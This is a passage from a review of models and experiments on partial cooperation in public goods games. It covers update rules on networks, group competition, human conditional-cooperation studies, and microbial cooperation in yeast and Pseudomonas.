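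Cooperation is impossible in principle only in a population with no death-birth steps, although rare death-birth steps help very little. Zukewich and colleagues conclude that results based on birth-death updating alone may not be robust. They found that population structure never makes cooperation harder than in a well-mixed population under weak selection and any mixture of birth-death and death-birth updating, even in the snowdrift game. The lattice's disadvantage in Lee and colleagues' simulations therefore depends on imitation and on payoffs having a strong effect.

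Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) proved in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that, under weak selection, birth-death updating never favours cooperation, whatever the initial number and arrangement of cooperators.

Whether cooperation spreads depends less on the order of birth and death than on which step depends on success. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four rules on networks in which every place has the same total weight of links. Cooperation can spread when a random player dies and successful neighbours compete to replace it. Under the same condition, it can also spread when a random player reproduces and its offspring tends to replace the least successful neighbour. It never spreads when success affects only who reproduces, or who dies, in the population as a whole, and the neighbour involved is random.

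### What this means for players who imitate

Death-birth updating also describes a kind of learning in which a player reconsiders its behaviour and chooses among its neighbours' behaviours according to their success, as *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* notes. If the player also considers its present behaviour, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed the number of neighbours plus two, or 6 for four neighbours, according to *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*.

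In most lattice simulations, a player instead compares itself with one neighbour and may imitate it. The two are adjacent, as under birth-death updating, so the same cancellation applies. When noise is high and the chance of copying changes in proportion to the payoff gap, a cooperator loses on average by its full cost. When noise is low, the chance of copying is no longer proportional to the gap, and cooperators can win by advancing along straight borders.

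The cancellation would also change Luo and colleagues' results. With linear returns, birth-death updating under weak selection would remove the extra return that players get from their network, raising the threshold for full contribution in groups of five from 3.57 to 5. In their game with diminishing returns, the stable contribution would fall from 0.53 to 0.46. Changing the switching rule therefore shifts a middle level that already exists, but with linear returns neither updating order creates one.

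Copying the most successful neighbour can eliminate a middle option too. In Herings, Peeters and colleagues (2019), *Naïve Imitation and Partial Cooperation in a Local Public Goods Model*, players on a circle play prisoner's dilemmas with their two neighbours. Altruists cooperate with both, egoists with neither, and partial cooperators cooperate with one neighbour with probability one half. Everyone then adopts the strategy with the highest average payoff nearby. Once the population stops changing, partial cooperators never coexist with altruists or egoists. Partial cooperators also limit the spread of altruists, who spread more easily when they start in fairly large groups.

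### The same rule between groups

Ispolatov and colleagues apply the same test to contributions of any value from 0 to 1, using a model in which groups compete as well as individuals. Most of their simulations placed 1,000 groups on a ring. Each group played against the groups on either side, using its members' average contribution, with a benefit of 2.5 and a cost of 1.

When one half of a successful group replaced a random neighbouring group, contributions collapsed faster if the choice of which group split depended more strictly on success. Ispolatov and colleagues explain that successful groups usually sit among other cooperative groups, so their offspring mostly replace cooperators.

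Cooperation lasted when half of a splitting group replaced the less successful of its two neighbouring groups. Suppose the splitting group has an average contribution of 0.5, the groups to its left average 0.6 and those to its right average 0.4. With a benefit of 2.5, the left neighbour earns 0.775 and the right 0.725, so the less cooperative right neighbour disappears. With a benefit of 1.8, the left neighbour earns 0.39 and the right 0.41, so the more cooperative left neighbour disappears.

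The comparison reverses when the benefit is 2, which is the number of neighbours times the cost, as in the death-birth example. The simulations on a square lattice of groups used a benefit of 4.5, just above the corresponding value of 4, and average contributions held at 0.59 and 0.51.

Ispolatov and colleagues also tried the reverse order, in which an unsuccessful group dies out first and the better of its neighbours splits to fill the place. Cooperation still persisted on the ring, at a somewhat lower level. If a random neighbour filled the place instead, cooperation was lost.

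A group's success relative to the whole population did not have to affect its chance of splitting. Without selection inside groups, contributions were highest when the group that split was chosen at random. With selection inside groups, a mild preference for splitting more successful groups raised contributions more than a strict preference for the best. When groups divided very unevenly, random choice was again best. Uneven division also raised contributions because it made the two new groups differ more, giving selection between groups more variation to act on.

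### Which assumption favours which outcome

The table gives the results for the assumptions in this section. Unless it states otherwise, payoffs are linear.

| Assumption | Outcome it favours |
|---|---|
| The middle option earns a positive payoff from defectors | The middle option spreads among defectors in a well-mixed population |
| The same payoffs, with players who imitate neighbours on a lattice | Defectors take over more often, especially if exploiting the middle option pays well |
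| The same payoffs, with players who try strategies themselves | All three strategies stay present, partly because of noise |
| The middle option gives a fixed share | It can't invade defectors in a well-mixed population |
| Players use their level as a probability | Results vary more between runs, mainly in small populations |
| Successful players reproduce into a random neighbour's place | No benefit from having neighbours, so contributions fall as in a well-mixed population |
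| Neighbours compete for an empty place | Higher contributions, and a higher middle level if returns diminish |
| Fixed partners with diminishing returns choose their own best contribution | Full cooperators, partial cooperators and defectors can coexist |
| Groups replace their less successful neighbours | Average contributions stay between the extremes despite selection inside groups |

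## What people and microbes do when they can contribute partly

Experiments with people and microbes can show which partial contributors in the models resemble real ones, because these subjects have their own habits and costs, not ones chosen by a modeller.

### A contribution for every possible average

An ordinary public goods experiment records one contribution per person per round. Someone who gives 10 of 20 tokens may always give half, or may be matching what they expect from the others. To tell these apart, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked each participant how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others.

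The 44 participants were Zurich students from fields other than economics, who played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and each token in the pool paid 0.4 to every member, so r was 1.6. Participants first chose a single amount to contribute. Then they filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each average the other three members might give, from 0 to 20.

Both decisions could cost money. A die roll picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three gave their simple contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8, an average of 6. If the fourth member's table listed 5 tokens for that average, the pool came to 23 and that member ended up with 24.2. Listing 0 instead would have left them with 27.2. A selfish player therefore enters 0 throughout the table. Everyone played only once, so nobody could gain by encouraging the others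 to give more later.

The tables fell into these groups:

| Type | People | What the table looked like | Average simple contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 | rises with the others' average | 8.4 |
| Free riders | 13 | zero everywhere | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | rises to about 10 tokens, then falls | 9.0 |
| Others | 3 | one token throughout, or no clear pattern | 12.7 |

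Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators exactly matched the others' average contribution. Most gave less, and 12 per cent of the entries in this group's tables were above that average. The hump-shaped players nearly matched the others' average up to 10 tokens, then gave steadily less as it rose further. Only one participant in the sample, who gave a single token throughout, clearly resembles the fixed partial contributors of most evolutionary models.

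### Larger samples

A sample of 44 people is too small to measure how common a type is when it makes up a tenth of the population. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. They applied one refined classification scheme to all of them, because the replications had not always used the same criteria. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, and free riding was frequent. Very few people gave a fixed amount above the minimum regardless of what others gave.

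*Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* includes a sample in which 43.6 per cent of participants were conditional cooperators and 24.8 per cent were free riders. The average contribution in that sample rose from 1 token when the others gave nothing to almost exactly 10 when the others gave all 20. When the others gave all 20, most people must have given close to nothing or close to everything, because the standard deviation was 9.1 tokens, and it would have been 10 if half had given nothing and half had given everything. When the others gave 10, contributions varied much less, with an average of 6.2 tokens and a standard deviation of 5.2.

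This looks like the split into high and low contributors that branching theory predicts, but the cause is different. Most of the high contributors in the table match what others give, so they would give little in a stingy group, unlike the high contributors in a branching model.

Estimates of the share of hump-shaped players vary. Otsubo and colleagues put it at about 10 per cent of participants across samples, citing laboratory studies from several countries and a field study of people who manage shared forests in rural Ethiopia. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) found only two hump-shaped players, or 0.7 per cent, among 265 people surveyed in Hungary. Respondents considered a game with groups of four, an imaginary 10,000 forints each, and a return of 0.5 per forint contributed. By Fischbacher and colleagues' criteria, 80.4 per cent of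 respondents were conditional cooperators and 6.8 per cent were free riders.

The Hungarian respondents received no payment, so they gained no money by exploiting a generous group. To justify this, the survey report cites earlier comparisons that found no effect of payment on contributions. Only 54 per cent of respondents correctly calculated a player's earnings in an example, but there were no hump-shaped players among those who answered both test questions correctly either.

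According to the survey, the label "conditional cooperator" is also too broad, because it covers people who consistently give less than the others. Reclassifying the answers showed that 42.6 per cent of respondents matched the others exactly, 16.6 per cent always gave at least as much, and 13.6 per cent gave at most as much. The distinction matters because, in the models, a small shortfall in giving can decide whether cooperation lasts.

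### Matching a little less than fully

Suppose everyone in a group gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens, they give 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and about 1 after ten rounds. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this partial matching is why contributions usually decline in repeated games, and that free riders speed up the decline. Their explanation assumes that people's rules for matching others stay the same as they gain experience. In support, participants who filled in a hypothetical second table after the experiment gave nearly the same answers as before.

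Partial contributions of this kind occur as cooperation declines. They are evidence that real partial contributors respond to others, as in Otsubo and colleagues' model, but not that their contributions last. The model's stable mixture also needs full cooperators, who are rare among real people: they made up 1.5 per cent of the Hungarian sample, compared with about 23 per cent of the simulated population in groups of 12. Otsubo and colleagues report that the mixture does survive when players match others' contributions slightly less than fully.

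The simulations come closer to the experiments when groups have four members, the size the participants played in. In these simulations, conditional cooperators took over almost completely. But the experiments had linear returns, so they had no threshold that would have made a hump-shaped rule advantageous.

Tables of this kind cannot rule out the models with fixed levels either. A player who imitates neighbours on a lattice also ends up contributing what the neighbours contribute, but chooses whom to copy by comparing earnings. Participants filling in the table see only what the others gave on average, so their entries cannot show whether they would copy someone who earned more.

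People respond to the shape of the returns. In the linear game, some people match others' contributions one for one. When returns diminish so that a middle contribution earns the giver the most, most of these people stop giving less than that amount. Giving less would leave everyone worse off. This supports the idea that diminishing returns can hold contributions at a middle level, although people reach that level by looking at the payoffs rather than through selection.

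### Does a finer choice raise contributions?

Most laboratory games let people give any number of tokens, so researchers cannot use them alone to measure how intermediate options affect behavior. That requires comparing versions of the same game with and without those options.

Gangadharan and Nikiforakis (2009), in *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?*, ran the linear public goods game with either two or ten possible contributions. Groups of four cooperated more when they had only two options. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, describe this effect as modest and limited to the early rounds, and report no difference between the two versions in pairs.

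Their own experiment found a much larger effect. In it, 142 people each played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. Games lasted a minute on average and ended unpredictably, and players could change their choice at any time. In half the sessions they could only cooperate or defect. In the other half they could also use a slider to choose any level in between, and a player's payoff depended on the others' average level.

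Without the slider, the average rate of cooperation was 57 per cent in pairs and 13 per cent in groups of nine. Cooperation was substantially lower with the slider, but the size of the drop depended on group size. With the standard payoffs, halfway through a session, Martínez-Martínez and Normann's regression implies a drop of about 25 percentage points in pairs and none in groups of nine, where few people cooperated even without the slider.

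Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate when they had two options, and their cooperation rates were 29 and 45 percentage points higher, respectively, in the last seven games than in the first seven. With the slider, however, cooperation mostly declined over the session, and almost no group reached full cooperation.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann found that too few players were willing to raise their contributions first, so the option to contribute partly did not help cautious players build cooperation step by step. Players could also easily contribute slightly less without openly defecting.

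People who can vary how often they cooperate may cooperate less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an experiment by Heuer and Orland in which participants chose how many of ten partners to cooperate with, and cooperated less than those who made a single choice.

### Strangers and thresholds

*Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation* (Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona, 2022) found the opposite among strangers. In the game, one player spends up to 6 points of effort to benefit another, then the roles switch and everyone gets a new partner from a group of twelve. Players saw only the group's average effort after each round, so they could not reward or punish anyone in particular. Each version had 96 participants, who also played the game in fixed pairs.

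In the all-or-nothing version, effort was 0 or 6. The other versions allowed steps of half a point. Full effort always brought the recipient 15 points, but partial effort did not always bring a proportional benefit:

| Version with partial effort | Benefit from an effort of 1.5 | Share of the greatest possible net gain | Cooperation among strangers, compared with all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
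| proportional benefit | 3.75 | 25 per cent | higher |
| benefit jumps at low effort | 8.25 | 75 per cent | higher |
| benefit jumps at high effort | 2.25 | 8 per cent | no increase |

In some versions of the experiment, strangers cooperated roughly 50 per cent more when they could help partly than when they had to choose between all and nothing. Camera and colleagues estimated how many participants followed each rule and found that the gain came with fewer people who never helped. A person who would not risk 6 points on a stranger might still risk 1.5 if this did some good.

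Having more options made no difference in fixed pairs. Camera and colleagues argue that this is because partners can already sustain cooperation by responding to each other. Their result does not directly contradict Martínez-Martínez and Normann's, because the two games also differed in timing. Camera and colleagues' players took turns, while Martínez-Martínez and Normann's players all acted at once and could react within a fraction of a second.

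Allowing partial contributions should also help when a public good requires a minimum total contribution, because a partial contribution can make up a small shortfall. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, found that people gave significantly more, and reached the threshold more easily, when they could contribute any amount than when they had to give all or nothing.

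Having more options lowered contributions or left them unchanged when the same people met repeatedly and returns were linear, but raised contributions among strangers and in threshold games. This pattern differs from what the linear models would suggest if finer choice never mattered, and from what Huang and Han found in the weak dilemma. These results don't show which contribution level would survive selection, because participants played for only about an hour and behaviours did not spread by earning more.

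### Rising temptation

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also varied the payoffs, so their experiment comes closest to testing what happens as the temptation to defect rises. Two full cooperators always earned 14 points and two defectors 10. A defector facing a full cooperator earned 18 in the standard version and 22 in the "offensive" version, while the cooperator earned 6 in both.

The offensive version is a good place to look for the advantage of partial cooperation in the weak dilemma, where a lower level leaves defectors less to gain. The payoff formula gives the following points for a pair:

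| Version | Both give everything | Defector against full cooperator | Both give half | Defector against half cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 14 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| offensive | 14 | 22 | 13 | 16 |

In the standard version, giving half halves both the gain from cooperating and the extra gain from defecting, so the dilemma is as strong as before. In the offensive version, a defector gains 8 points over mutual cooperation at full contribution but only 3 at half, while mutual cooperation at half still earns 3 of the 4 points gained at full contribution. Half-contributors should therefore be less tempted to defect. Martínez-Martínez and Normann reach a similar conclusion from the theory of repeated games, where players in this version need less patience to sustain partial cooperation than full cooperation.

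In the offensive version too, participants cooperated less with the slider than without it. Raising the defector's payoff from 18 to 22 reduced cooperation by about 12 percentage points when people had two options. With the slider, the drop was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This could mean that partial cooperators are less sensitive to temptation, as Huang and Han's model implies, but cooperation was also lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

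Temptation also affects people whose choices depend on what others do. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found that conditional cooperation is more common when a player gains less by defecting and when defection would hurt the other player more. They conclude that it is not a fixed trait. A population may consist mostly of conditional cooperators at one level of temptation but not at another. By contrast, Otsubo and colleagues' players inherit their rule.

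None of these experiments directly tests whether full and partial contributors coexist as temptation rises. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's cooperation rates with the slider are averages, so a rate of 0.3 could come from 30 per cent of participants contributing fully and the rest nothing, or from everyone contributing at 0.3. A direct test would run one graded game at several levels of temptation, show participants what their neighbours gave and earned, and track each person's contributions for long enough to see which amounts people abandon.

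### Enzymes that feed the neighbours

Microbes evolve in the laboratory, and each cell can contribute more or less by changing how much of a molecule it makes. Baker's yeast cannot easily take up sucrose, so it secretes an enzyme, invertase, that splits the sugar into glucose and fructose outside the cell membrane. Making the enzyme uses the producer's energy and material, but most of the glucose and fructose drifts away to other cells.

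Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, estimated that about 99 per cent of the sugar produced by the enzyme invertase escapes the cell that made it. They mixed normal yeast with a mutant that makes no invertase. The mutant could invade a population of producers, and over a wide range of conditions producers could also invade a population of mutants, so the two strains coexisted stably even in well-mixed cultures.

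This happens because sugar has diminishing returns, so a little helps a starving cell far more than a well-fed one. If growth rises with the 0.15 power of the sugar available, a lone producer that keeps 1 per cent of its sugar would grow half as fast as a cell that gets all of it, ignoring the burden of making the enzyme. The surrounding non-producers would hardly grow at all. Producers therefore grow faster than non-producers when they are rare, but more slowly when they are common. Gore and colleagues shifted the outcome by changing the burden of making the enzyme or by adding glucose.

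Competition between normal yeast and a strain that makes no invertase supports the models in which full contributors and defectors coexist because returns diminish. It does not show whether partial contributors could replace them. That depends on how the cost of making invertase rises with the amount made, which this experiment cannot measure.

Normal yeast, however, adjusts how much it contributes. It makes little invertase when glucose is plentiful and more when glucose runs low, which Gore and colleagues point out is the best strategy in a snowdrift game. Such a cell is closer to the falling side of the hump-shaped rule than to a conditional cooperator.

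### Bacteria that make some of the molecule

Bacteria often lack iron because most of it occurs in forms they cannot absorb. Many species release siderophores, small molecules that bind iron and carry it back to any cell with the right receptor. The main siderophore in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is pyoverdin. A cell without the genes to make pyoverdin can still use what others release.

Jiricny, Diggle and colleagues (2010), in *Fitness correlates with the extent of cheating in a bacterium*, collected mutants that made between 1 and 96 per cent as much pyoverdin as the normal strain, and grew each mutant alone and together with the normal strain. This range of production comes closer to the contribution levels in the models than a comparison of producers with non-producers does.

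In mixed cultures, the less pyoverdin a mutant made, the better it did relative to the normal strain. The normal strain did better beside mutants that made more. On their own, mutants that made more pyoverdin grew better. These results match the order of payoffs in the linear public goods game. No intermediate producer had an advantage over both higher and lower producers, which supports the view that selection pushes contributions to the extremes.

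This evidence is weaker than it looks because each mutant competed only with the normal strain. The experiment does not show whether a strain that makes half as much could hold out against one that makes almost none, which is the most important contest for partial cooperators. Diminishing-returns models also predict that low producers have an advantage over full producers when production is above the stable level. A test for such a level would require intermediate strains to compete with both higher and lower producers, starting from both rare and common, at several iron concentrations, because pyoverdin brings little benefit once the cells have enough iron.
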